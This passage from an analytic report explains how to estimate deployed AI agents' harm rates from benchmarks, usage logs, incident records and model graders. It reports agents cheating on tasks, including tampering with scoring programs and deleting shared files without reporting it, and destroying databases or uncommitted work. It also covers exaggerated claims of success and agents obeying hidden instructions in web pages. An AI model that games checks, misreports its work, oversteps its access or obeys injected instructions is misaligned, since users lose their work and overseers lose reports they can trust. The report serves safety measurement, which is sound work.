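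The reported harm rate also depends on whether unfinished runs are counted. In the safeguard test, the agent with the reviewing model in place completed 28 tasks safely and 15 unsafely, and left two unfinished. The unsafe share is 33.3% of all runs but 34.9% of completed ones. The difference is small here because nearly every run finished.

It is much larger for less capable agents. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, tested 13 agents on websites, phones and simulated robots, using tasks they had altered to include a risk. They recorded separately whether each agent finished the job and whether it stayed safe. In one part of the benchmark, a model plans a robot's chores step by step. GPT-5's results there support four different harm rates:

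| What the rate measures | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Unsafe runs as a share of all runs | 69.6% |
| Runs that were completed but unsafe, as a share of all runs | 41.0% |
| Unsafe runs as a share of completed runs | 62.3% |
| Broken safety conditions as a share of all conditions | 54.0% |

The 41.0% is most comparable to the *OSGuard* figure because both count runs in which the agent finished the job but broke a safety condition. It excludes the 28.6% of runs in which GPT-5 failed at the chore and also did something unsafe. Those runs also matter to someone who has to live with the robot, so the combined 69.6% is the better value for h1.

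The rate per condition is lower than the rate per task because one task can have several safety conditions. If the robot meets two of three conditions, the whole task counts as unsafe, but only a third of the conditions count as failed. The choice of rate also changes how models compare. GPT-5 and InternVL3.5 were each safe on 30.4% of tasks, but GPT-5 met 46.0% of the safety conditions and InternVL3.5 met 35.8%. Both comparisons are valid, but the mixture formula requires the rate per task if π is the share of tasks with a hazard.

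Li and colleagues warn that the safety scores for phone agents are artificially high because the agents rarely got far enough to trigger the risk. GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older model, was unsafe in 20.8% of all runs and GPT-5 in 32.0%, but among the runs each model completed, about 28% were unsafe for both. Much of the older model's lower overall rate comes from runs in which it neither finished the task nor did any damage.

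In *ShellBench*, the test of personal assistants, Koc and colleagues report that agents failed a safety criterion in 17.1% of all attempts and in 11.2% of the 40,871 attempts that met every criterion for correct work. The lower figure is useful to someone who always catches and rejects faulty work, because it covers only the attempts that would pass that check. It is less useful for judging an agent that sends emails or deletes files before anyone has looked.

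Whether GPT-6 Luna or Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher failure rate depends on whether all attempts are counted or only correct ones. Luna failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of all attempts and Opus in 16.2%. Among correct attempts, the rates are 7.9% for Luna and 14.2% for Opus. Luna's work was correct in only about a fifth of its attempts, against more than half for Opus. Its correct attempts were probably on easier tasks, where there may also have been less to go wrong. The 7.9% is therefore poor evidence that Luna is the safer assistant.

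Including tasks with no safety criteria lowers the rate over all attempts. If 10 of the 100 tasks had none, the rate on the other 90 would be 19.0% rather than 17.1%. Including attempts that failed every criterion can raise the rate. Koc and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that the agent may have delivered nothing. Leaving these attempts out lowers the safety failure rate of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 20.6% to 15.8%. An agent that produces nothing can count as unsafe in *ShellBench*, because an omission can fail some safety criteria, whereas an agent that makes no progress on a phone task in *BeSafe-Bench* usually counts as safe.

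The *GPT-5.5 System Card* reports a score of 0.90 for avoiding destructive actions, but not the number of tasks or the share that put a user's work at risk. If every task put work at risk, the conditional harm rate is 10%. If only half did and the model caused no damage in the rest, it is 20%. At the company's hazard prevalence of 1%, and with no harm on other tasks, the harm rates in deployment would be 0.1% and 0.2%.

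The mix of tasks matters even more. OpenAI also tested whether models could undo their own changes at the end of a long job without destroying the user's. In these harder cases, GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only 57% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the general test (0.88 against 0.86), but on the long jobs it preserved the user's work 8% of the time, against 53% for GPT-5.4. The small difference on the general test may be chance, but a customer who chose between the two models on that score alone could have picked the one far more likely to destroy work at the end of a long job.

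### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing results from its own tests of many developers' models. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 18.6%.

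Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This is the same kind of damage as in the folder example. Other forms of cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores the work, may not directly harm anyone, so the cheating rate doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

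The scores support comparisons between models on these 25 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Astra and Sol could be due to a few runs. But the scores don't give the chance that an agent will cheat on a customer's next task. If each scenario offers an opportunity to cheat, the score is a conditional rate, and the customer still needs to know how often their own work offers such an opportunity. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for customers to judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

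The average also gives every scenario the same weight. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. An agent that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, as would an agent that cheated in one run in 25 of every scenario. If the first agent cheated only when clearing shared storage, a team that spends a tenth of its tasks on that would see it cheat in 10% of tasks, while a team that never does it would see no cheating. Both teams would see the second agent cheat in 4% of tasks.

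The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, draws a broader conclusion about tasks where the stakes are higher. This has some support in Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. That is a good reason to investigate a model that cheats in half its runs. It doesn't provide a number for the formula, because an agent that cheats in 8% of low-stakes scenarios could cheat more or less often when the stakes are higher.

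## Estimating how often hazardous situations occur in real use

For agent A, the calculations assumed that 1% of the staff's tasks contain a hazard. A real company would have to estimate that figure. The most direct way is to draw tasks at random from its logs and have someone check each one for a hazard, regardless of how the agent handled it. If 10 tasks in a sample of 1,000 contain one, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

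Outsiders rarely have logs of real use, and the AI companies that hold them often can't read them for privacy reasons. Analysts can instead use public accident records or ask people who know the work, but both sources have serious gaps.

### Incident records

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of accidents, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. They state that the registry cannot provide failure rates because it has no count of all the tasks agents carried out.

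The number of public accidents depends on how many tasks people run, how many of those are hazardous, how often the agent does harm in hazardous tasks, and how often someone reports the harm. Suppose agents have run ten million tasks and do harm in 30% of hazardous ones, ten accidents have become public, and we ignore background harm. If people report one accident in ten, there were about 330 hazardous tasks, a prevalence of 0.0033%. If they report one in a thousand, the prevalence is 0.33%.

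Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs a flight safety reporting system, warns that its reports cannot show how often events happen in total. Analysts can still calculate airline accident rates because they have separate counts of departures.

Proportions within a registry can also be misleading. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm. But 285 are researchers' demonstrations or disclosures of vulnerabilities, and only five of those involved harm. If researchers had published twice as many, with the same share involving harm, the overall share would have been 24% without any change in real use.

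Incident records are better for finding out which hazards exist. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, studied 199 incidents, 72 of which caused real-world harm. In 62 of those 72, no attacker was involved, and the agent was doing what its task required but missed an ordinary danger, such as a database shared between development work and a live website. A company can check its own systems for the same arrangement.

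The researchers then rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. With enough work, an incident record can therefore be used to estimate how often agents cause harm in the situation it describes, but not how often that situation occurs. The records also need checking, since Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports they collected and found two that the original sources contradicted. One was a headline that blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, although the broadcaster's investigation had blamed human error.

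### Expert judgement

People who know a workplace can estimate how often hazards occur where no records exist, but they tend to miss hazards that cause no damage. An employee who gives agent A 1,000 tasks a year at 1% prevalence will encounter about ten hazards. Seven of them will cause no damage, and the employee probably won't notice those.

Administrators' knowledge is more reliable when they can count something. For example, they can check what share of software projects run their tests on a live database. If 2% do, and 10% of the agent's tasks involve running tests, about 0.2% of tasks contain this hazard, assuming those projects get a typical share of the work.

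A small sample can then rule out a badly wrong guess. If the true prevalence were 1%, a random sample of 300 tasks would have about a 5% chance of containing no hazard. A rough range is sometimes enough, as it was for choosing between agents A and B.

### Counts from coding-agent logs

Researchers now have large public collections of coding logs. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from open-source developers who chose to log their work publicly. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) searched 355,942 calls from a smaller release of that collection for commands that are hard to undo: forced pushes, which can overwrite colleagues' changes; hard resets, which discard uncommitted work; and recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. They found 1,148,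 or 0.3% of calls.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for damage instead. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions for places where a developer corrected or complained about the agent, and found 16,118 such breakdowns. In 1,361 of them, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11, or about one per 1,900 sessions, the damage was hard to reverse, for instance when the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

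The true rate could be higher, because the search misses any damage that the developer overlooked or repaired without comment. It could also be lower, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of a checked sample. If the model wrongly gave the most serious label to one in 1,500 of the milder breakdowns, that error alone would produce 11 cases. About 5,800 of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so this count and the count of risky commands partly cover the same work.

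Counting damage doesn't show how common hazards are either. A session in which the agent finds a user's uncommitted work and leaves it alone is hazardous, but it isn't counted in the 11. The same limitation applies to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which describes a search of 8,600 real transcripts for misbehaviour such as exaggerated claims of success.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that is a better starting point for a direct estimate. It covers 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform, from 40,565 popular public repositories, and doesn't depend on volunteers. It includes failed sessions, and the logs contain the user's request and each command with its result. A researcher could draw whole tasks at random and label them for hazards. (A developer could also replay recorded tasks with a new model, which forecasts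 harm without a separate estimate of prevalence.) The estimate from labeled tasks would apply to public projects and to agents that start each session in a fresh sandbox. A user's forgotten files are unlikely to be in such a sandbox, so the folder hazard is probably rarer there than on a laptop.

### Anthropic's sample of tool calls

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers more kinds of work than these logs, though nearly half of that work is still software engineering. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on its models. It gave its model Claude each call, along with the instructions and conversation that led to it. Claude classified whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved, and rated the action's risk from 1 to 10.

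Claude judged 0.8% of calls irreversible, or about 8,000. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The 73% figure is best read as an upper limit, because Anthropic's manual check found that Claude was nearly always right when it ruled out human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Apparent human involvement was lower on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%).

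On the risk scale, 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic published average scores for groups of similar calls: 1.1 for routine monitoring of computer systems, 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, and 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. These scores measure how bad a mistake would be rather than whether the task contains a trap, so they don't convert into a prevalence. A low average can also include rare dangers, since a group would still average about 1.1 if one call in 100 scored 10 and the rest scored 1. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements.

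Many of the riskiest groups are probably tests. In the group with the highest published average risk, 6.0, agents were building hidden ways to steal API keys and disguising them as normal software features. Anthropic believes that many such high-risk calls come from security evaluations, and it can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders ever takes place. Unless analysts remove the tests from this traffic, their estimates of how often hazards occur in real use will partly reflect the hazard shares that test designers chose.

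The sample's bias towards long workflows can also make irreversible actions look rarer than they are per job. Suppose one coding job makes 200 calls, none of them irreversible, and 40 customer-service jobs make five calls each, with only the last call irreversible because it sends an email. Only 10% of the calls are irreversible, but 98% of the jobs include one.

### Why an irreversible action is only a proxy

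Most irreversible actions an agent takes are probably what the user wanted. An email to a customer can't be unsent, but sending it is dangerous only if something about the task makes a mistake likely, such as two customers with the same name.

A hazardous task may also contain no command that looks irreversible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues, the agent has to fix a bug, and the damage happens when it runs the project's tests, a routine step in programming. Current models wiped the database's records in about half of the runs when the tests used the live database, but left them intact in all 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one. A search for dangerous commands would not distinguish between these two versions of the task.

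The count of irreversible actions also depends on the agent. If an agent asks the user before deleting a file it is unsure about, the log may contain no deletion even though the folder was hazardous. A company that replaced a reckless agent with a careful one would see fewer irreversible actions even if π stayed the same.

The proxy is still useful for deciding which tasks to check. Suppose 30% of a company's tasks include an irreversible action, and a hand-checked sample shows that 2% of those tasks are hazardous, against 0.5% of the rest. The overall share of hazardous tasks is then 0.30 × 2% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 0.95%. An analyst who checked only the tasks with an irreversible action would miss more than a third of the hazardous ones.

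Whoever checks the logs needs to know the state of the computer as well as the commands. A log may show that the agent deleted a file without showing that it was the only copy. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the breakdowns they found, and suggest recording snapshots of the project alongside the conversation.

### Converting calls to tasks

h1 and h0 are per-task figures, so a per-call figure has to be converted before it can be used with them. If each call independently has the same chance q of being irreversible, the chance that a task of n calls includes at least one irreversible call is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. At Anthropic's 0.8% per call, that is 7.7% for a task of 10 calls and 33% for a task of 50.

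Independence is unlikely, though. An agent that deletes one old folder may well delete several more, while an agent that is explaining code may delete nothing all day. An exact formula allows for this clustering:

share of tasks affected = average irreversible calls per task ÷ average irreversible calls per affected task

A 50-call task has 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 irreversible calls on average. If each task with any irreversible calls has four, only 0.4 ÷ 4 = 10% of tasks have any.

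| Calls per task | Tasks affected if calls are independent | Tasks affected if each has four irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 2% |
| 20 | 15% | 4% |
| 50 | 33% | 10% |
| 200 | 80% | 40% |

An analyst could estimate the average per affected task from a modest number of complete logs, even if the main data set consists of unconnected calls. Differences in task length also affect the estimate. If half the tasks have 10 calls and half have 90, the average is still 50 calls, but the calculation that assumes independent calls gives 30% instead of 33%.

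The logs that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched average about 65 calls per session. If the 1,148 risky commands they found occurred independently and every session had that length, about 19% of sessions would include at least one. If each affected session contained four risky commands, the share would be about 5%.

Such conversions must distinguish between a "task" and a "session". On GitHub's platform, a session is one execution of the agent, and a task can include several sessions. Richards and colleagues report an average of 46 calls per session, but dividing all the calls by the number of tasks gives about 78 per task. They also note that other studies often use "session" for what their data set calls a task.

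### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Reading thousands of logs by hand is slow, so analysts usually have a model label them. Two numbers describe the model's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of hazardous episodes it flags, and *specificity* is the fraction of hazard-free episodes it leaves unflagged.

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 10,000 episodes, of which 50 (0.5%) are hazardous, it flags 45 of those 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 hazard-free episodes, or about 100. It therefore flags about 1.4% of all episodes, nearly three times the true prevalence, and about 69% of its flags are false.

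Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. The flagged fraction is made up of correct and false flags:

flagged fraction = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (flagged fraction + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

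Here that is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 ÷ 0.89 = 0.5%, the true prevalence. But the correction works only if the analyst knows the specificity very precisely. The next table uses the same flags with different assumptions:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.0% | −0.63% |
| 98.5% | −0.06% |
| 99.0% (correct) | 0.50% |
| 99.5% | 1.06% |

An error of half a percentage point in specificity would either double the estimate or make it negative, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would give a corrected prevalence of 0.56%.

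To measure specificity, people have to label a *calibration set* of episodes and compare their labels with the grader's. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 hazard-free episodes, the 95% interval for its specificity runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%. Across that interval, the corrected prevalence would range from −0.4% to 1.0%. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled episodes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to build the calibration set that makes the interval narrower. The company should use the whole interval when calculating its reweighted harm rate.

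Having people check the flags takes less work. In the example there are only about 145, and removing the false ones leaves 45. Dividing 45 by the sensitivity of 90% gives 50 hazardous episodes, without requiring the specificity. Tang and colleagues did a similar check with a second model pass, which rejected 46% of the breakdowns that the first pass had found. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining breakdowns to be genuine.

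Checking flagged cases doesn't recover the hazards that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on model graders for agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a grader that found about a fifth of known defect patterns. In one case it flagged nothing, which is very weak evidence that no defects were present. For graders like this, the paper estimates that a flag rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 29% to 56%, assuming no false flags. It presents that range as a rough illustration because sensitivity was measured per pattern and the flag rate per turn.

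The correction also becomes unstable when a grader is barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that this happens because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is then close to zero. With 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged fraction moves the estimate by ten points. The same paper notes that analysts can reuse a calibration for another model only if the grader's error rates stay the same. A company that changes agents should therefore recheck the grader on the new agent's logs.

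Anthropic's 0.8% is small enough for grading errors to matter. A grader that wrongly marked one reversible action in 125 as irreversible would report 0.8% even if no actions were irreversible. Anthropic validated its classifications on internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' calls by hand.

### How prevalence changes over time

Even an accurate estimate of prevalence goes out of date as people give agents different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. If 4% of operating tasks and 0.5% of all others were hazardous throughout, the growth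 in operating tasks would raise the overall prevalence from 0.99% to 1.24%.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the share of sessions in their logs in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. Access matters too, because an agent with a password to the live database can encounter hazards that an agent confined to a test folder can't.

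People are also checking less of what agents do. In the February study, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check by default on several plans.

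Less checking mainly raises the conditional harm rate, because the hazard is present whether or not someone can stop the agent in time. It can also raise prevalence indirectly if people who no longer have to approve each step give the agent longer jobs with more access. An analyst who updates π but keeps an h1 measured under close supervision would miss the increase in the conditional harm rate.

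Changes in how sessions are recorded can look like changes in risk. In late 2025, GitHub briefly logged requests for code review as agent sessions. Between 24 November and 8 December, these requests made up 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in the AgentLogs collection. If none of them contained a hazard, the measured prevalence per session would have fallen by almost two-thirds in those two weeks. The company can catch such effects by labelling a new sample about once a month and calculating the prevalence separately for each kind of task.

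### Hazards chosen by an attacker

These methods assume that the frequency of a hazard doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. This is reasonable for a messy folder, which doesn't become messier because an agent is bad at tidying it. It may not hold for instructions hidden in a web page, because an attacker can try different wordings, keep the ones that work and aim them at the agents most likely to obey. The frequency of the hazard then depends partly on the conditional harm rate.

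Past frequency can therefore be a poor guide to future frequency, and π may have no stable value to estimate. A trick that nobody has discovered appears in no logs, but it may appear in thousands of web pages a week after someone publishes it. A defence can make a trick rarer if attackers give up, or it can lead them to switch to another trick that the logs don't yet contain.

For these hazards, the company can calculate harm under several stated attack rates. If an agent obeys hidden instructions in 20% of the tasks that contain them, attacks on one task in 10,000 would cause harm in an additional 0.002% of all tasks, and attacks on one in 100 would cause harm in an additional 0.2%. The company can reasonably use the higher figure to decide whether to let the agent read strangers' emails while it has access to the payroll, even if no attack has ever been recorded.

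## Reweighting results by type of situation

The estimate of 0.50% for agent A applies one average harm rate to all types of hazard. It multiplies the 1% of real tasks that contain a hazard by 30%, the agent's average harm rate on the suite's 100 hazardous tasks. That average depends on which hazards the designers picked. If agent A does worst on hazards that are common in the suite but rare in the office, the estimate is too high, even if the 1% figure is correct.

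The remedy is to calculate the harm separately for each kind of task and then add up the results. Statisticians call each group of tasks a *stratum* and the method *stratified estimation*. Pollsters use it when they have interviewed too many pensioners. They calculate the pensioners' average separately and weight it by pensioners' share of the population.

### The calculation step by step

The company first sorts the suite's hazardous tasks by type of situation. Suppose 40 involve *lone copies*, such as the folder with the only copy of a week's edits. Another 30 involve *lookalikes*, such as two customers with the same name. The last 30 involve *live systems*, where a command meant for a test server would also reach the server that customers use.

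It then works out agent A's harm rate in each group, and labels a sample of real tasks by the same rules to find each group's prevalence. Multiplying the two gives the group's contribution to harm in real use. The hazard-free tasks contribute their own share multiplied by the background harm rate, as before:

deployment harm rate = sum over hazard types of (prevalence × harm rate) + (1 − π) × h0

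| Kind of task | Share of real tasks | Harm rate in the suite | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone copies | 0.20% | 30% | 0.0600% |
| Lookalikes | 0.75% | 15% | 0.1125% |
| Live systems | 0.05% | 45% | 0.0225% |
| Hazard-free | 99.00% | 0.2% | 0.1980% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.3930% |

The three hazards together contribute about 0.20%, compared with 0.30% when the company pooled them. The pooled figure is too high because lookalikes, which agent A handles best, make up three quarters of the hazards in the office but less than a third of those in the suite. With the 0.20% from hazard-free tasks included, the total falls from 0.50% to 0.39%.

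Reweighting can also raise the estimate of harm. If live systems made up 0.75% of real tasks and lookalikes 0.05%, the hazards would contribute about 0.41%, and pooling would understate the harm.

### What has to be true

The groups must cover everything that happens in real use. Suppose 0.1% of the staff's tasks contain a hazard that nobody thought to test, and agent A does harm in half of them. Those tasks add 0.05 percentage points to the true harm rate, but the people labelling the log will probably count them as hazard-free. Zhao warns that weighting cannot replace observations from regions that the tests left out. The company can at least keep a group for tasks that its labellers cannot place. If 0.1% of tasks end up there, the harm rate in that group could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total rate is between 0.39% and 0.49%.

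The groups also must not overlap. A task can contain both a lone copy and a live system, and if the labellers count it in both groups, its harm enters the sum twice. They can put such tasks in their own group or always assign them to the more serious one, as long as they follow the same rule for the suite and the log. To check for overlap, they can test whether the prevalences of the hazard types add up to the share of tasks with any hazard.

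Finally, reweighting assumes that agent A does harm equally often in test tasks and real tasks of the same kind. This may be false if, for example, planted lookalikes are harder to spot than real ones. Narrower groups make this assumption more plausible, because the tasks in each are more alike. But the suite has only 30 lookalikes, and splitting them into six groups would leave five tasks in each, too few to measure a harm rate.

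### How the uncertainties combine

Both numbers in each product are estimates. Suppose the company estimated its prevalences by labelling 4,000 real tasks, of which 30 contained lookalikes, 8 contained lone copies and 2 involved live systems. The table gives each estimate's standard error (the typical size of its chance error) as a percentage of the estimate. If the two errors are independent, the percentage error of the product is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares.

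| Kind of task | Error in prevalence | Error in harm rate | Error in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone copies | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Lookalikes | 18% | 43% | 47% |
| Live systems | 71% | 20% | 74% |

For lookalikes, most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 test tasks. For live systems, most of it comes from having only two cases in the log, so more testing would hardly reduce it.

Errors in different groups partly cancel, so the sum is more certain than its parts. The hazards' contribution of 0.195% has an error of about 31%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just under 0.1% to just over 0.3%. A more cautious estimate, using the worst end of every range at once, is above 0.5%. A figure that high is very unlikely if the errors are independent, but it is a fair bound if they are not, for example because the same labeller misjudged all three kinds of hazard in the same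 direction.

The hazard-free term is much less certain than any of these. If agent A does no harm in its 100 hazard-free episodes, the 95% upper limit for h0 is about 3%, or 15 times the true value. The company then can't claim an overall harm rate much below 3%, however carefully it sorts the hazards. It needs thousands of hazard-free episodes before the sorting makes much difference to the overall rate.

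### Operational profiles for language models

Software engineers already have a framework for this kind of sum, in which the list of strata and their prevalences is called an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure when the tasks arrive in the profile's proportions.

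HIP-LLM groups tasks into *domains*, such as coding, and divides those into *subdomains*, such as data-science code. An analyst multiplies the success rate in each subdomain by that subdomain's share of the domain, adds the results, and does the same across domains. Where a subdomain has few test results, its estimate relies on the others in the same domain, assuming that a model's skills in related tasks are similar. The shares can be fixed numbers or probability distributions. Because these Bayesian estimates also depend on what the analyst believed before seeing any data, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues run the calculation with many starting beliefs and report the range of answers.

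Their results show how much a model's failure rate can depend on the task mix. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If the second kind of question made up 10% of a user's work and the first kind made up the rest, GPT-4o would fail on about 13% of tasks. If the second kind made up 90%, it would fail on about 41%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from about 11% to 15%. A user who doesn't know their own task mix can therefore predict Sonnet's failure rate fairly well, but not GPT-4o's.

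Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set the shares in their profiles in proportion to the sizes of the test sets, which made reasoning 85% of the work and coding 15%. They present these shares only as a stand-in for real use. They also ran a simulation in which they knew the true reliability, 58.6%. With small samples, HIP-LLM's error was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points using a profile based on data-set sizes and 0.4 to 1.2 using the true profile. With large samples, the profile based on data-set sizes gave the smaller error. The two profiles happened to give nearly the same average, so the simulation is a weak test of how much a good profile helps.

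The definition in terms of future tasks is useful for agent A. If each task independently has a 0.393% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 33% over 100 tasks and 98% over 1,000. But the assumption of independence is doubtful for agents, because a file deleted in one task may be missing in the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agents from their method for this reason. Zhao adds that an agent's profile would have to include the state of its environment, its tools and permissions, and when people intervene.

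Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extended HIP-LLM to systems of several models and replaced exact prevalences with intervals. Suppose a log has M tasks, of which m belong to a group. The analyst adds s imaginary tasks to the log. Placing all of them outside the group gives the lower end of the interval, and placing all of them inside it gives the upper end:

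lower end = m ÷ (M + s)  
upper end = (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

For agent A's live systems, with two cases in 4,000 tasks and s = 2, the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.10%. It narrows as the log grows, but it accounts only for the analyst's ignorance before seeing the log, not for sampling error. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the same data is far wider, from about 0.006% to 0.18%.

Tunctürk and colleagues' case study is a system in which three models read a chemical's page in an official European database and vote on which hazard warnings it lists. They assumed that 20% of requests would be for chemicals with a single warning, and estimated that the system would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened to between 2.9% and 6.7%. The low end combines the lowest failure rates with the most favourable mix of requests, and the high end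 combines the highest failure rates with the least favourable mix. Most of the width was already there when the share was fixed at 20%, so more testing would narrow the range more than a better usage log would.

Tunctürk and colleagues ran each of the nine chemicals through every model ten times, and their main estimate counts all those runs as independent evidence. When they counted each chemical once, the range grew to between 4.8% and 41%. Running one task ten times shows how consistent a model is on that task, but gives little evidence about other tasks in the group. They also sorted the chemicals by the number of warnings on the official record, which is the answer the system is supposed to find. Nobody could sort incoming requests that way, so a real assessment has to define its strata by something visible in the log.

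### Corrections to chatbot results

Yu and colleagues, who criticise safety benchmarks for relying on pass-fail proportions, propose a simple version of the same calculation for chatbots:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table below is the product of the table's inputs.

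| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Published result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The published results for the last two categories are wrong. An appendix to the paper lists Haiku's refusal rate as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, the reverse of the main table. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. Yu and colleagues therefore seem to have swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results in the main table, but not their prevalences. The swap makes violence look like the more common problem, when sexual content is six to ten times as common, depending on which refusal rates are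 used.

Their broader point still holds despite the error. Haiku's failure rates differ by a factor of about nine across the four categories, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because users ask for sexual content over a hundred times as often as they raise self-harm.

Calibrating by prevalence can change how models rank on the total, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does so within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same prevalence. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on a plain average of the four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. Weighted by prevalence, Opus would comply with such a request in about 2.0% of all conversations and Llama in 1.4%. Opus does worse because it refused a smaller share of the sexual requests, which are by far the most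 common of the four categories in real use.

The formula has no equivalent of h0, the term for harm in ordinary conversations. It also counts every reply that isn't a clear refusal as a failure, although AIR 2024 has a separate score for ambiguous replies. It applies the failure rate on test prompts to all real conversations in a category, many of which are probably milder than the test prompts. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample and that they want to show a pattern rather than estimate a risk precisely.

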